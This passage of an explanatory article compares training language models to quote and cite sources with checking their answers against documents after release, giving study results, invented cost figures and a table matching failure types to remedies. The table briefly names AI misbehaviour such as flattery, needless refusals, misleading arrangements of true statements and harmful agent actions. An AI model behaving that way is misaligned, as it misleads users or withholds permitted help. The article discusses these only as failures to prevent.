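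Developers can also train models to cite sources, which lets a checker go straight to the cited document instead of searching a whole corpus. Zhang, Marone and colleagues point out that these models can still give wrong or irrelevant citations, and that citations are harder to verify than quotations. Quoting and citing could work well together. If the Pellorin chatbot quoted the leaflet's sentence about the daily limit and named the leaflet and its date, a program could confirm the wording, and a patient could see that the leaflet was old.

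### Training once or checking every answer

In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI tested an early verifier on school mathematics problems. Using it to choose among a small model's answers improved results about as much as making the model 30 times larger. But the verifier has to run for every question, while training happens only once per model.

Zhang, Marone and colleagues made a similar comparison on factual text. They had the untrained Llama 2 model write 32 answers to each question and picked the one with the most quotation:

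| Method | Search-engine questions | Questions from a web forum | Continuing Wikipedia passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.9% | 26.8% | 25.7% |
| Best of 32 answers | 50.4% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Quote-Tuning, one answer | 54.5% | 41.4% | 59.2% |

Training did better on all three, and the trained model generates only one answer per question in use, instead of 32. Even if Quote-Tuning had needed 32 practice answers for each of its 20,000 training questions, picking the best of 32 would generate as many answers after 20,000 questions from users. However, both methods aim to increase quotation, and training might not do so well against a checker that consults documents the model has never seen.

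Li and colleagues compared their training method with chain-of-verification, in which a model drafts an answer, asks itself questions about the draft, and revises it. Chain-of-verification left Qwen2.5-14B's FActScore almost unchanged, at 46.0%, and made its answers much less complete, while training raised the score to 61.2%. This was a hard test for chain-of-verification because the model checked itself without documents and had not yet been trained to follow instructions. The result is therefore weak evidence about how a separate checker with a good corpus would perform.

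Another way to save money is to train a model on answers that an expensive process has produced and a checker has accepted. Salas (2026), in *Governance Records as Supervision*, tried this on puzzles about moving blocks into a required arrangement. Qwen3-14B solved 30 of 80 new puzzles when it could reason at length, and one when it had to answer immediately. Salas then trained it on 24 plans that it had written using lengthy reasoning and that a separate planning program had accepted. After training, it solved 57 of the 80 without lengthy reasoning, in about 1/56 of the time it had taken with lengthy reasoning.

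Eight further training runs gave between 45 and 70 correct solutions, so the improvement was robust. The checker's contribution was less certain. In one comparison, the model got 102 solutions out of 160 after training on plans the checker had selected, and 69 after training on plans the model had selected itself, but this advantage didn't hold up reliably in eight repeats. The comparison was also fairly weak because 13 of the 24 puzzles had only one candidate plan, so every method had to choose it. These findings come from a single author's preprint about puzzles with exact rules, and results for factual answers may differ.

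Thorough checking takes many searches and a lot of computation. Li and colleagues measured 50 answers and found that FActScore needed about 52 searches and 56,000 input tokens per answer, while VeriScore needed 33 searches and about 336,000 input tokens. During training, a developer runs the checker only on practice answers. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained with one pass over about 4,000 questions, with four answers to each, so their checker judged roughly 16,000 answers. A company that checked a million delivered answers in the same way would run the checker more than 60 times as often.

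Suppose, with invented prices, that training costs $20,000 and prevents an average of 0.5 false claims per answer, while a check costs 2 cents and stops 0.4. The cost of each false claim prevented depends on how many answers the model gives before its replacement:

| Answers given | Training alone | Checking alone |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 40 cents | 5 cents |
| 800,000 | 5 cents | 5 cents |
| 10,000,000 | 0.4 cents | 5 cents |

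A hospital with a modest number of questions should therefore probably start with a checker, while a developer with millions of users should train first. After training, each check catches fewer false claims. If the checker stops only 0.1 false claims per answer, stopping each one costs 20 cents. That may be worth paying to prevent an overdose but not to correct an album's release date, so an operator could reserve thorough checks for claims that could hurt someone.

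The cost of training also recurs whenever the developer replaces the model or wants it to learn new facts.

### Which failures to leave to training or checking

In this table, "checking" means comparing answers with reference documents after release. Where training and checking both help, they help most when the checker used after release differs from the one used in training.

| Failure | Best handled by | Reason |
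|---|---|---|
| A price, law or dose changed after training | Checking | The operator can replace a document the same day |
| A wrong detail about a customer's own contract | Checking | The contract was not in the training data |
| A misquotation or an invented citation | Both | Training can make answers easier to look up, and a lookup can test each one |
| A confident guess at an obscure fact | Both | Training can teach the model to abstain, and a checker can catch guesses that the corpus contradicts |
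| A missing safety warning | Both, in part | A checklist can reward its inclusion, and a checker that compares the whole answer with the leaflet may notice the gap |
| Flattery, cruelty or a needless refusal | Training | The answer may contain no claim that a document could contradict |
| True statements arranged to mislead | Training | Each statement passes a separate check |
| Accurate instructions for causing harm | Training, with a filter | A good reference document would support them |
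| A harmful action by an agent | Training, with limits on permissions | An action is neither true nor false |
| An error in documents used for both training and checking | Neither | Training teaches the error and the checker approves it, so someone has to consult another source |
| A question that no document answers | Neither | Training can teach the model to express uncertainty, but neither approach can supply the missing answer |
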